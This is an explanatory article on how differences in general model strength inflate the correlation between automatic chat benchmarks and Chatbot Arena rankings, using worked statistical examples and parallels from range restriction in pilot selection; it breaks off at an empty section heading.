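# How differences in model strength inflate the agreement between chat benchmarks and Chatbot Arena

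## What does it mean for a chat benchmark to agree with Chatbot Arena?

A chat benchmark ranks large language models, such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, by how well they respond to open-ended requests. It consists of a fixed set of prompts and an automatic procedure for scoring the answers. Its builders need evidence that the ranking reflects what people prefer, and they usually cite its correlation with Chatbot Arena (Arena for short, and for a time LMArena), a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. That correlation depends on which models are compared as well as on the benchmark, and including both very strong and very weak models can raise it.

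### From votes to scores

The research organisation LMSYS opened Chatbot Arena in spring 2023. A visitor types any prompt and receives two answers side by side, from models that the platform picks. The visitor then chooses one of four options: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*). The site shows the models' names only after the vote, so a model's reputation cannot sway it. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) reported in *Chatbot Arena* that LMSYS had gathered about 240,000 votes on some 50 models by January 2024. The text ranking that Arena (2026) published on 22 November used 9.2 million votes and covered 427 models.

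No visitor compares 427 models, so the ranking has to come from pairs. Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives every model $m$ a single number $\xi_m$ and sets the probability that $m$ beats a rival $m'$ at

$$P(m \text{ beats } m') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_m - \xi_{m'})}}$$

The chance that one model beats another depends only on the difference between their numbers, so two models with equal numbers each win half the time. Arena chooses the numbers that make the actual votes most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss. The fit can also compare two models that were never paired, provided that votes link both of them to common opponents.

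LMSYS first used the Elo system from chess, which adjusts two players' ratings after each game and so gives recent games more weight. That suits chess players who improve with practice, but most language models do not change after release. *Chatbot Arena* (2023), an LMSYS post from December of that year, explains that the Elo ratings had varied too much and that Bradley-Terry, which ignores the order of the votes, gave steadier ones.

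The chess scale survived the change. Arena multiplies the fitted numbers by 400 and adds 1,000, a cosmetic step that puts them in the range of chess ratings. The result is the Arena score. With powers of ten in place of powers of $e$, as in chess, the expected win rate of model A with score $R_A$ over model B with score $R_B$ is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

A 100-point gap implies that the higher-rated model wins $1/(1 + 10^{-0.25})$, or about 64%, of the time. A 200-point gap implies 76%, and a 400-point gap 91%. On the November 2026 leaderboard, the top fifteen models were within 34 points of one another, so the first should beat the fifteenth only about 55% of the time. The leader, Gemini 4 Carbon at 1,527, was 222 points above the small model Granite 4.1 8B, which implies a win rate of 78%.

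Each score also depends partly on chance, because other visitors with other prompts would have produced a slightly different number. Arena therefore gives each score a 95% confidence interval. Chiang and colleagues tried two ways of computing it. The bootstrap refits the Bradley-Terry model many times on random resamples of the votes and measures how much the scores vary. The "sandwich" estimator is a formula that stays valid in large samples even if the Bradley-Terry model describes the votes imperfectly. They chose the sandwich estimator because its intervals were narrower when there were many votes.

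A model's interval narrows as it gets more votes. According to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese weekly round-up of the Arena tables, Gemini 4 Carbon had 1,527 ± 10 points on 4,255 votes in late November, while an older model, Claude Opus 4.6 in its "High" setting, had 1,503 ± 3 on 84,109 votes. Gemini 4 Argon was second with 1,520 ± 5. The two Gemini models' intervals overlap, so it was not yet clear from the votes which was better. Arena shows this uncertainty by printing a "rank spread" beside each rank, which gives the best and worst positions the model could hold given every model's interval. Closely matched models take the most votes to separate, so LMSYS chose to show visitors those pairs more often than lopsided ones.

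Chatbot Arena's voters change over time, but this hardly affects the ranking. Chen and colleagues followed 1.26 million votes on pairs of unchanged models and found that the share of "both are bad" verdicts rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 2024, when most of those votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend.

### Scoring with a language-model judge

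A developer cannot put a half-finished model before the public and wait for several thousand votes. A chat benchmark replaces the prompts from Chatbot Arena's visitors with a fixed list, and uses a language model, called the judge, to evaluate the answers instead of the visitors. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides any such system into four parts: the prompts, the judge, the kind of verdict the judge gives (a grade for one answer or a choice between two), and the rule that combines the verdicts into one score per model.

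Three benchmarks recur in the literature, and they differ in their questions, judging and scoring. MT-Bench has 80 questions in eight categories, each with a follow-up question. In its standard form, the judge grades every answer from one to ten, and the model's score is the average. AlpacaEval has 805 single questions. Its judge, GPT-4, compares the model's answer with that of a fixed reference model, and the model's score is the share of comparisons it wins. Because judges tend to favour long answers, a later "length-controlled" version corrects the win rate for length.

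LMSYS built Arena-Hard from prompts that visitors had entered in its Chatbot Arena. *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, its post of April 2024, describes how LMSYS sorted 200,000 of these prompts into more than 4,000 topics, had language models rate them on seven criteria such as specificity and complexity, and drew two prompts from each of 250 highly rated topics. To score a model, a judge (a version of GPT-4 Turbo) compares its answer to each of the 500 prompts with the answer of an older model, GPT-4-0314, and gives one of five grades, from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Judges tend to favour an answer for its position, so LMSYS repeats every comparison with the order reversed, which gives 1,000 verdicts per model. A Bradley-Terry fit turns the verdicts into strengths, and the published score is the implied win rate against GPT-4-0314. GPT-4-0314 itself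 scores 50.0 by definition, while Llama 3 70B scored 41.1 and Llama 2 70B scored 11.6. Each model cost about 25 dollars to evaluate.

The score depends heavily on the judge. When LMSYS replaced the judge with Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3 Sonnet's score rose from 46.8 to 63.6, and GPT-4-0613's fell from 37.9 to 30.6. The benchmark itself provides no way to tell which judge is right, so Arena serves as an outside standard.

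### Three correlation coefficients

Suppose that five invented models, A to E, have both an Arena score and a benchmark score:

| Model | Arena score | Benchmark score | Arena rank | Benchmark rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,400 | 60 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1,380 | 64 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1,300 | 40 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 1,220 | 16 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 1,200 | 20 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

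The benchmark gets the broad order right, but it swaps A with B and D with E. Three statistics are commonly used to summarize such a table, and all of them run from −1 (exactly opposite) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (full agreement).

Pearson's correlation works on the scores themselves and measures how close the points come to a straight line. With $x$ for the Arena scores, $y$ for the benchmark scores and a bar for the average,

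$$r = \frac{\sum (x - \bar{x})(y - \bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x - \bar{x})^2 \, \sum (y - \bar{y})^2}}$$

The averages are 1,300 and 40. The numerator is 7,840 and the denominator is about 8,002, so $r$ is 0.98.

Spearman's correlation, written $\rho$, is Pearson's formula applied to the ranks in place of the scores. When no two models tie, it reduces to a sum over the differences in rank, $d$, for $n$ models:

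$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 4}{5 \times 24} = 0.8$$

Kendall's tau, written $\tau$, looks at pairs. Five models make ten pairs. A pair is concordant if both rankings put the same model ahead and discordant if they disagree. Eight pairs are concordant here, and two (A with B, D with E) are discordant:

$$\tau = \frac{8 - 2}{10} = 0.6$$

Tau is the easiest of the three to interpret. Without ties, the share of pairs in the same order is $(1 + \tau)/2$, which is 80% here. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) studies how the choice of reference model changes a benchmark's ranking, using Arena's text leaderboard as the human ranking. It reports an average tau of 0.48 against that leaderboard, or roughly 74% of pairs in the same order.

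Spearman and Kendall also weigh mistakes differently. If the benchmark had put A third, behind B and C, and left D and E in their proper places, there would again be two discordant pairs and tau would stay at 0.6. Spearman would drop to 0.7, because squaring makes one shift of two places count more than two shifts of one place. A tau of 0.6 and a Spearman of 0.8 can describe the same pair of rankings, so a figure is hard to interpret without knowing which coefficient it is. Many reports also multiply by 100 and print "94.1%" for a Spearman correlation of 0.941, which is easy to misread as a share of correct decisions.

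In the invented table, the models in each swapped pair are only 20 Arena points apart, a gap at which the better one wins about 53% of the time. The benchmark ranked every easy pair correctly and got both of the hardest pairs wrong, yet Pearson's coefficient was still 0.98.

### Agreement with Arena as a test of validity

Developers usually defend a new chat benchmark by running it on a set of models that already have Arena scores and computing the correlation between the two sets of scores, most often Spearman's. If the correlation is above 0.9, they offer the benchmark as a cheap substitute for Arena, and other developers use it to compare models that are not yet on Arena.

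LMSYS validated Arena-Hard in the same way. On twenty models, it reported a Spearman correlation with Arena's English-language ranking of 94.1% for Arena-Hard, 91.3% for MT-Bench and 90.8% for length-controlled AlpacaEval. LMSYS also used this correlation to choose between judges, and Arena-Hard's figure fell to 77.0% when Claude 3 Opus replaced GPT-4 Turbo. Because Spearman ignores the uncertainty in both rankings, LMSYS reported a second measure of agreement that uses the confidence intervals, but most later work has quoted the rank correlation. Gao and colleagues put the usual figure for AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard at around 0.95 and say this is why researchers rely on these benchmarks when they fine-tune models, that is, train an existing model further to make its answers more helpful. Their own combination of Arena-Hard's prompts with an open judge, Llama 3.1 70B, did well by the same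 standard, at 0.93.

The practice continued in August 2026, although the numbers had changed. In *JudgeArena*, Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026) built a common software framework for AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, and checked a range of judges against Arena. They used 100 English prompts from a released set of Arena votes and the twenty models with the most votes in that set. With ordinary language models as judges, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3.1 Flash, the Spearman correlations ranged from 0.67 to 0.78. Even the highest had a 95% interval from 0.47 to 0.92, a width one should expect with only twenty models.

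Lushtaku and colleagues found lower agreement even though their judges were mostly newer than those behind the 2024 figures. They attribute this to the models under test, which were stronger and much closer to each other in strength than in the earlier studies. The comparison cannot prove that, since the prompts, judges and scoring method also changed. But the twenty models that LMSYS used in 2024 did differ widely. Their Arena-Hard scores ranged from 8.6 for Vicuna-33B to 82.6 for GPT-4 Turbo, a difference in strength that almost any visitor could have noticed.

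Anyone relying on a high correlation with Arena therefore needs to know which models were in the set and whether another test, even one not designed specifically to measure what Arena's voters like, would have correlated as highly.

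## How can differences in strength alone produce a high correlation?

If the models differ widely enough in ability, most well-designed tests will rank them in nearly the same order as Arena. A much stronger model writes better code, makes fewer factual mistakes and follows instructions more closely, so it wins more votes and also scores higher on tests that have nothing to do with voters' tastes. Scale confounding occurs when two rankings agree because both follow this broad capability, or general strength, whether or not they have anything more specific in common.

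Statisticians have long known a simple version of this problem, in which mixing different groups can produce a correlation that is absent within every group. *Pearson's Shock*, a lecture slide on the history of the subject, quotes Karl Pearson's warning about such correlations, which he called "spurious". Udny Yule's textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* states the same result for two sets of records.

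Suppose half the models in a set are old and half are new. The old models average 1,200 Arena points and the new ones 1,400, with a standard deviation of 33 points within each generation. A benchmark, rescaled to the same units, has the same gap between generations and the same standard deviation within them, but within each generation its scores are unrelated to Arena's. Each generation's average is 100 points from the overall average, which contributes $100^2 = 10{,}000$ to the covariance and to both variances. The variation within generations adds $33^2 = 1{,}089$ to each variance and nothing to the covariance. The correlation over the whole set is therefore 10,000/11,089, or 0.90, even though the benchmark can't predict which of two models from the same generation scores higher on Arena.

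### A model of the scores

Real models do not fall into two tidy groups, so it helps to let general strength vary continuously. Write the Arena score of model $i$ as a sum of three parts, each measured from the average of the set:

$$R_i = g_i + p_i + e_i$$

Here $g$ is general strength. The preference-specific part, $p$, covers whatever makes voters like a model's answers more or less than its strength would predict, such as tone or layout. The last term, $e$, is random noise in the votes.

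*LiveBench* (2024) may show an example of the preference-specific part. It presents a benchmark that checks answers against known solutions instead of asking a judge. The benchmark's scores correlated at 0.91 with Arena, but Google's Gemini 1.5 models did noticeably better on Arena than on LiveBench. The paper suggests this is because people prefer the models' output style, though it did not test this.

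Now take two benchmarks. Benchmark A shares general strength and the preference-specific part with Arena. Benchmark B shares only general strength:

$$A_i = g_i + p_i + a_i \qquad\qquad B_i = g_i + b_i$$

The terms $a$ and $b$ are the benchmarks' own noise. Actual benchmarks report percentages or grades, but multiplying a score by a positive constant or adding a constant to it doesn't change Pearson's correlation, so we can express everything in Arena points.

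We assume that the parts are independent, and we write $\sigma_g$, $\sigma_p$ and $\sigma_e$ for the standard deviations of general strength, the preference-specific part and each noise term. The variance of each score is then the sum of the variances of its parts, which is $\sigma_g^2 + \sigma_p^2 + \sigma_e^2$ for both the Arena score and benchmark A, and $\sigma_g^2 + \sigma_e^2$ for benchmark B.

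For the covariance of Arena with A, multiply the two sums out. Products of independent parts average to zero, which leaves only $g$ times $g$ and $p$ times $p$, or $\sigma_g^2 + \sigma_p^2$. For B only $g$ times $g$ is left. A correlation is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the variances:

$$r_{RA} = \frac{\sigma_g^2 + \sigma_p^2}{\sigma_g^2 + \sigma_p^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

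$$r_{RB} = \frac{\sigma_g^2}{\sqrt{(\sigma_g^2 + \sigma_p^2 + \sigma_e^2)(\sigma_g^2 + \sigma_e^2)}}$$

Noise increases the standard deviations in the denominator of a correlation but doesn't change the covariance in the numerator, so it lowers the correlation. Yule's textbook derives this result for errors of observation in general.

The term $\sigma_g^2$ appears in every numerator and denominator. As it grows, the other terms matter less, and both correlations approach 1. Its size depends on which models the developer chose to include.

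### The same benchmarks on two sets of models

Let the preference-specific part have a standard deviation of 20 points and each noise term one of 15. Take first a broad set of models, with a standard deviation of 100 points in general strength. The correlations over this set are the pooled correlations:

$$r_{RA} = \frac{10{,}000 + 400}{10{,}000 + 400 + 225} = \frac{10{,}400}{10{,}625} = 0.98$$

$$r_{RB} = \frac{10{,}000}{\sqrt{10{,}625 \times 10{,}225}} = \frac{10{,}000}{10{,}423} = 0.96$$

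Benchmark B doesn't measure the preference-specific part, yet its correlation with Arena scores is 0.96. General strength accounts for 94% of the variance in Arena scores here, and the preference-specific part for under 4%, so ignoring the latter barely lowers the correlation.

Now keep the benchmarks as they are and choose models of similar strength, with a standard deviation of 15 points in place of 100. The restricted correlations are

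$$r_{RA} = \frac{225 + 400}{225 + 400 + 225} = \frac{625}{850} = 0.74$$

$$r_{RB} = \frac{225}{\sqrt{850 \times 450}} = \frac{225}{618} = 0.36$$

The gap between the two correlations has grown from 0.02 to 0.38. It widens gradually as the spread shrinks. With a spread of 50 points the correlations are 0.93 and 0.86, and with a spread of 30 they are 0.85 and 0.69. Benchmark A measures everything systematic in the Arena score, so its drop to 0.74 comes entirely from noise. A low restricted correlation is therefore not enough to show that a benchmark is bad.

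In practice, a developer would not detect the pooled gap of 0.02. If the true correlation is 0.96 and twenty models are drawn at random, the observed correlation falls between about 0.90 and 0.98 in 95% of samples, by the usual large-sample approximation. Benchmark B could easily show a higher correlation than benchmark A by chance.

The numbers are invented, but the contrast between the broad and narrow sets remains under two changes to them. A noise term of 15 points is high for Arena, where a 95% interval of ±10 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 5. Lowering Arena's noise to 5 and leaving the benchmarks' noise at 15 gives correlations of 0.99 and 0.97 in the broad set, and 0.84 and 0.42 in the narrow one. The second change gives benchmark B a specialty that voters do not reward, as a test of competition mathematics might have. With the original noise and a standard deviation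 of 20 points for that specialty, B's correlation is 0.94 in the broad set and 0.26 in the narrow one.

The assumption of independence is harder to defend. Arena's scoring method treats the randomness in one model's results as unrelated to the randomness in another's, and *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) finds that this fails for related models, such as two versions from one family. On 2024 votes left out of the fit, the odds that Arena's scores imply between related models were too close to even by about 9% on the log-odds scale. Shared noise would explain this, because quirks common to both answers cancel out and the better model wins more reliably than the scores predict. Another explanation, which the paper's results don't rule out, is that voters judge similar answers by their differences. Either way, the overall ranking hardly changes, because most votes are between unrelated models.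 The error matters more for a restricted comparison, which may include many related models.

### Why rank correlations do not solve the problem

Spearman's correlation and Kendall's tau use only the order of the models, so a single model with an extreme score cannot dominate them as it can dominate Pearson's correlation. However, a wide spread in model strength can still inflate both measures.

A wide spread in general strength makes models easier to rank correctly. In the broad set, the difference in general strength between two randomly chosen models has a standard deviation of 141 points ($100\sqrt{2}$), while the difference in their preference-specific parts has a standard deviation of only 28. For most pairs, voters' specific tastes are too weak to reverse the order set by general strength, so a benchmark that ignores those tastes still ranks the pair correctly.

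If the scores follow a joint normal distribution, standard formulas convert a Pearson correlation $r$ into the other two:

$$\rho = \frac{6}{\pi} \arcsin\frac{r}{2} \qquad\qquad \tau = \frac{2}{\pi} \arcsin r$$

They give the following values when applied to the four unrounded correlations above. The last column is $(1 + \tau)/2$, the share of pairs that the benchmark puts in the same order as Arena.

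| Spread of general strength | Benchmark | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall | Pairs in Arena's order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 points | A | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 93% |
| 100 points | B | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 91% |
| 15 points | A | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 76% |
| 15 points | B | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 62% |

Twenty models make 190 pairs. In the broad set, benchmark A would on average order about 177 of these pairs the same way as Arena, and benchmark B about 173. In the narrow set, A would match Arena on about 145 pairs and B on about 118, compared with an average of 95 if the pairs were ordered at random.

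Kendall's tau separates the two benchmarks slightly better than Spearman's correlation in the broad set, but it also depends on which models the set includes.

Published figures roughly match the formulas' predictions. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), the full paper on Arena-Hard, gives both coefficients for twenty leading models of the time. Length-controlled AlpacaEval had a Spearman correlation of 0.881, which converts to a predicted tau of 0.70, and its actual tau was 0.705. Arena-Hard had a Spearman correlation of 0.949, a predicted tau of 0.80 and an actual tau of 0.853. *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024) compared Kendall's tau with Pearson's correlation across pairs drawn from more than 40 benchmarks, with varying subsets of models. The two coefficients rose and fell together along nearly a straight line ($r^2 = 0.85$),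 with Pearson's about 0.2 higher, so changing the coefficient mostly changes the scale of the answer.

### Range restriction

Psychologists who design selection tests have studied the same effect for more than a century, usually because it made their correlations too low rather than too high. An employer gives applicants a test, hires those who do well, and later correlates test scores with job performance. The employer has performance records only for the people hired, who all had similar scores, so the correlation among them is low. Psychologists call this range restriction.

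The best-known demonstration comes from the Second World War. *Pilot Selection Methods* (Carretta and Ree, 2000) retells it from Robert Thorndike's 1949 book. The US Army Air Corps admitted 1,036 applicants to pilot training without regard to their scores on five aptitude tests. A composite of the tests correlated at 0.64 with the outcome of training. Thorndike recomputed the correlation for only the 136 trainees who would have met the strict standards then in force, and it fell to 0.18. For one test of physical coordination, the correlation fell from +0.40 to −0.03.

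Carretta and Ree (2021), in *Correction for Range Restriction*, trace the formulas for this effect to Pearson in 1903 and to Thorndike. For selection directly on one of the two variables, let $u$ be that variable's standard deviation after selection divided by its standard deviation before. A correlation of $r$ before selection then becomes

$$r' = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2 u^2}}$$

Psychologists normally use the formula in reverse, to estimate the correlation among all applicants from the correlation among those hired. The formula assumes that the relation is a straight line and that the scatter around the line is the same everywhere.

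General strength is not directly observable, so the obvious substitute is to choose models with similar Arena scores. In the worked example, this gives higher correlations than holding general strength itself to a narrow range. Arena scores there have a standard deviation of 103 points in the broad set and 29 in the narrow one. When general strength was held to a narrow range, the correlations were 0.74 for benchmark A and 0.36 for benchmark B. If a developer instead reached 29 points by selecting on the Arena score, the formula gives 0.80 for A and 0.69 for B.

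The two benchmarks look much more alike under this selection because models can reach the same Arena score in different ways. One may be strong but write in a style that voters dislike, while another may be weaker but write in a style they like. Models with similar Arena scores therefore still differ in general strength, and benchmark B still benefits from tracking that strength.

Carretta and Ree also describe range enhancement, the reverse of range restriction, in which a sample more varied than the population of interest gives a correlation that is too high. Some studies cause it by comparing only extreme groups. The formulas for range restriction can also correct for range enhancement, but Carretta and Ree cite a 2005 review that found no examples of anyone doing so. A validation set that runs from an obsolete small model to the current leader also gives too high a correlation if the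 benchmark's users only want to compare leaders.

### What goes into general strength

In this account, general strength is a common cause. It raises the Arena score and the benchmark score separately, so the two correlate even if they have nothing else in common. According to Yule's textbook, this kind of illusory correlation arises in a mixed population only if the third characteristic, here general strength, is related to both of the others. If a benchmark's scores did not depend on general strength, testing a wider range of models would not raise its correlation with Arena.

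"Scale" is a loose shorthand for that common cause. Strictly, it means a model's size, counted in parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), or the amount of computation used to train it. Size alone doesn't fully explain differences in strength. Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B have about the same number of parameters, but Llama 3 scored far higher on Arena-Hard because of how Meta trained it.

Release date is often a better guide, because newer models tend to be trained with more computation, better data and better methods. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a capability index to track the price of AI services, found a Spearman correlation of 0.88 between that index and release date across 757 models. It then checked the index against Arena and another capability index, but noted that "[a]lmost any competent capability measure would pass these checks."

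The research organisation Epoch AI gives the same warning about the correlations in its collection of benchmarks. General capability closely follows training compute and release date, so the range of models tested on a benchmark strongly affects its correlation with others. Epoch AI gives the example of measurements by the evaluation organisation METR, which cover models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Almost any benchmark would rank those two models in the same order.

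Post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and give helpful answers, raises general strength by improving results on many tasks at once. It also affects the preference-specific part by shaping tone, length and layout. Two models with the same parameter count, compute and release date can therefore differ in both. Controlling for parameter count alone would leave much of the scale confounding in place.

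### Is general strength a confounder or the target?

A serious objection to calling any of this confounding is that general strength is most of what Arena measures and most of what a chat benchmark ought to measure. People vote for a model because it solved their problem, and it solved their problem because it is strong. If so, a comparison that removes general strength removes the signal. *Auto-Arena* (2024), which proposes a benchmark in which models debate one another before a panel of model judges, treats Arena scores as a trustworthy indicator of "human preferences and general capabilities" together. By that standard, benchmark B's 0.96 is justified, since the benchmark puts the models in nearly the right order.

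The objection is correct about one use of the correlation. The pooled correlation is the right measure of whether a cheap test can sort a mixed collection of models into roughly the order that voters would give them, because that order partly reflects general strength.

However, developers of chat benchmarks usually claim more. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* presents Arena-Hard's rank correlation over twenty leading models as alignment with human preferences. If alignment means only that Arena-Hard ranks strong models above weak ones, the correlation supports the claim, but a similar correlation would support the same claim about benchmark B, which doesn't measure the specific things voters like. If alignment means that Arena-Hard does measure those things, the pooled correlation is very weak evidence, because general strength is a confounder that would have made the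 correlation almost as high even if the claim were false.

The distinction matters in practice because testing models with open-ended prompts and a language-model judge costs more than using an exam with an answer key. People pay the extra cost because these tests are supposed to measure something the exam misses.

Pilot selection offers a close parallel. Carretta and Ree (2000) describe a US Air Force study of 223 pilot trainees that tried out a structured interview covering topics such as motivation and self-confidence. The interview scores correlated at 0.21 on average with passing the course, but adding them to a prediction based on ability tests did not improve that prediction. The interview had apparently measured what the paper and computer tests already covered, at greater expense.

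The same check can distinguish the two invented benchmarks even in the broad set. If we hold benchmark B's score fixed, using a partial correlation, the correlation between benchmark A and Arena is 0.73. The figure would be much lower for a real benchmark that measured only general strength, with no more precision than B. This test keeps all the models and measures what a benchmark adds to a plain test of ability, rather than how closely it agrees with Arena on its own.

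General strength and preference may be hard to separate. If formatting were purely a matter of taste, removing its influence from the votes should make a human-preference ranking agree better with tests of capability. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) made this adjustment for 116 models on Compar:IA, a French site similar to Arena, and the ranking's correlation fell on all seven capability benchmarks in the comparison. These are point estimates and don't prove that the unadjusted ranking is better, but they suggest that stronger models also tend to format their answers in ways that win votes. The worked example assumed that strength and preference were independent. If they rise together, benchmark B's correlation also reflects some of the preference-specific part, and the pooled correlations of A and B move even closer together.

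Which correlation deserves more weight depends on the choice a user faces. Psychologists have had a similar argument about studies of pilots. Diane Damos objected in 1996 to correcting these studies for range restriction, because airlines never test an unscreened population and the uncorrected figure describes the people they do test. Carretta and Ree replied in 2021 that the right reference group is the applicants who show up for testing. On both views, the correlation should describe the group from which someone has to choose. A company deciding between a small, cheap model and an expensive one is choosing across a wide range of strength, so the pooled correlation is the relevant one. A laboratory comparing this week's version of its model with last week's is choosing within a very narrow range, where benchmark B would be nearly worthless.

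## Does nearly any test agree with Arena when the models differ widely?

If general strength produces most of the correlation with Arena, then tests not designed to predict votes should also correlate highly with it when the models differ widely. In published results, broad exams of knowledge and reasoning do, and some correlate with Arena almost as highly as chat benchmarks. Not every test correlates highly, though, and simple facts about a model, such as its size, predict its Arena score less well than a good exam does.

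### Exams that predict votes

*EQ-Bench* (Paech, 2023) tests the emotional understanding of language models with 60 questions. Each question presents a tense dialogue and asks the model to rate, from 0 to 10, how strongly a character would feel each of four emotions. The score depends only on how close the ratings come to reference answers that Paech chose, so a pleasant writing style doesn't raise it.

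EQ-Bench scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.94 with Arena scores. Paech's appendix lists eleven models with both scores. Their Arena scores range from 884 for a 12-billion-parameter OpenAssistant model to 1,181 for GPT-4. By the Arena formula, GPT-4 should win about 85% of the votes against the OpenAssistant model.

EQ-Bench's correlation with MMLU was even higher, at 0.97. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam of some 14,000 questions across many academic and professional subjects. Paech concludes that emotional understanding can stand in for a model's broad intelligence. That fits the explanation that general strength is a common cause, but it also makes the 0.94 correlation weak evidence that EQ-Bench measures anything about emotions that voters care about.

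Ten models in the appendix have scores on EQ-Bench, MMLU, MT-Bench and Arena. Across these ten models, the Pearson correlations with Arena are 0.99 for MT-Bench, 0.98 for MMLU and 0.94 for EQ-Bench. Of the 45 possible pairs, MMLU reverses Arena's order for only one (Llama 2 70B and Vicuna-33B) and ties one other. A developer in 2023 could have used these figures to present MMLU as a chat benchmark, even though it consists only of multiple-choice questions.

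Spangher, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Project MPG*, got a less clear result with newer models, which ranged from the small Phi-3 and Gemma 2 9B to OpenAI's o1-preview. They combined short tests of factual recall, social bias and problem solving into one score. Its Pearson correlation with Arena scores was 0.92, compared with 0.77 for MMLU. But MMLU had the higher rank correlation, at 0.85 compared with 0.69. The published p-values imply that the four correlations come from sets of different sizes, with roughly nine to thirteen models each, so they don't show which test agrees better with Arena. All four are still high for tests with short, checkable answers.

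Perlitz and colleagues provide a wider comparison. They used results published up to January 2024 and computed Kendall's tau between pairs of benchmarks over twenty models drawn at random, which mixes strong models with weak ones. The tests had the following agreement with Arena, with the last column again showing $(1+\tau)/2$:

| Test | What it consists of | Kendall's tau with Arena | Pairs in Arena's order |
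|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Open questions, model judge | 0.87 | 94% |
| AlpacaEval (version 2) | Open questions, model judge | 0.82 | 91% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exam | 0.76 | 88% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Difficult reasoning puzzles | 0.72 | 86% |
| AGIEval | Admission and qualification exams for people | 0.66 | 83% |
| Hugging Face Open LLM Leaderboard | Average of several automatic tests | 0.36 | 68% |

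The two chat benchmarks agree most with Arena, but MMLU orders 88% of pairs the same way Arena does, only three percentage points fewer than AlpacaEval. Twenty models are too few to tell most of these tests apart by their agreement with Arena. By a standard approximation, a tau of 0.76 has a 95% interval from about 0.59 to 0.87. Perlitz and colleagues found that the tau between Arena and MT-Bench could range from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on which models were compared.

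In the same matrix, AlpacaEval and MT-Bench had a tau of 0.57 with each other, while each had 0.75 with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. If both agreed with Arena mainly because they measure what people like in an answer, they should agree more with each other than with MMLU. The difference could be chance at this sample size, but it is in the direction we would expect if general strength explained the agreement.

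### One capability or several?

In *Benchmark scores are well correlated*, Epoch AI looked for the same pattern among 15 newer benchmarks, without using human votes. It sorted them into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, and calculated Spearman's correlation for every pair, with at least five models in common for each. The median correlation was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same group, only 0.11 higher than the 0.68 for two from different groups.

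Psychologists see this pattern in people's test scores. In 1904 Charles Spearman, who also devised the rank correlation, observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a general factor to explain it. His work led to factor analysis, a method for finding a small number of hidden variables that could account for the correlations among many tests.

Factor analysis of language models' test scores often finds one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. According to the literature review in *One Capability or Many?* (2026), Ilić and Gignac found an average correlation of 0.73 between twelve tests across 591 models. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the first component explained 90% of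 the variance in scores on five benchmarks.

Epoch AI builds its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) on the assumption that one number is enough. The underlying formula, from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), sets the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ at

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ controls how steeply scores rise with capability. The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. Since the curve always rises, the formula implies that every benchmark with a positive $\alpha_b$ would rank the models in the same order if there were no noise. Actual benchmarks rank models similarly enough for the index to be useful. Its median correlation with the benchmarks it is built from is 0.90, but the lowest is 0.46.

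Other researchers find more than one factor. *One Capability or Many?* mentions a study by Burnell and colleagues that found three factors in 27 tasks, and one by Maimon and colleagues that found eight in 44 benchmarks. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) also extracts eight skills and correlates each separately with Arena scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval, a programming test, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, although some pairs of tests in that analysis share as few as five models.

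Tests that measure different factors can still all correlate highly if the factors rise together. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that in Burnell and colleagues' results, the comprehension factor correlated at 0.43 with language modelling, 0.51 with reasoning, and 0.70 with the logarithm of the model's parameter count. A stronger model would usually do better on all three factors.

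The share of variance that the first factor explains rises with the range of models, as the correlation with Arena does. Factor analysis therefore shows how widespread the effect is, but it cannot be used to estimate how much of it would remain among similar models.

These results also suggest that two ordinary tests should correlate at about 0.75, which is the correlation when one factor accounts for 75% of the variance in each test and they share nothing else. That is close to the averages above and well below the 0.9 or more that developers report for chat benchmarks. Pooled correlations as high as MMLU's 0.98 in Paech's data require a test that measures general strength unusually well, as a long exam on many subjects can, or an unusually wide range of models.

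### Tests that agree less

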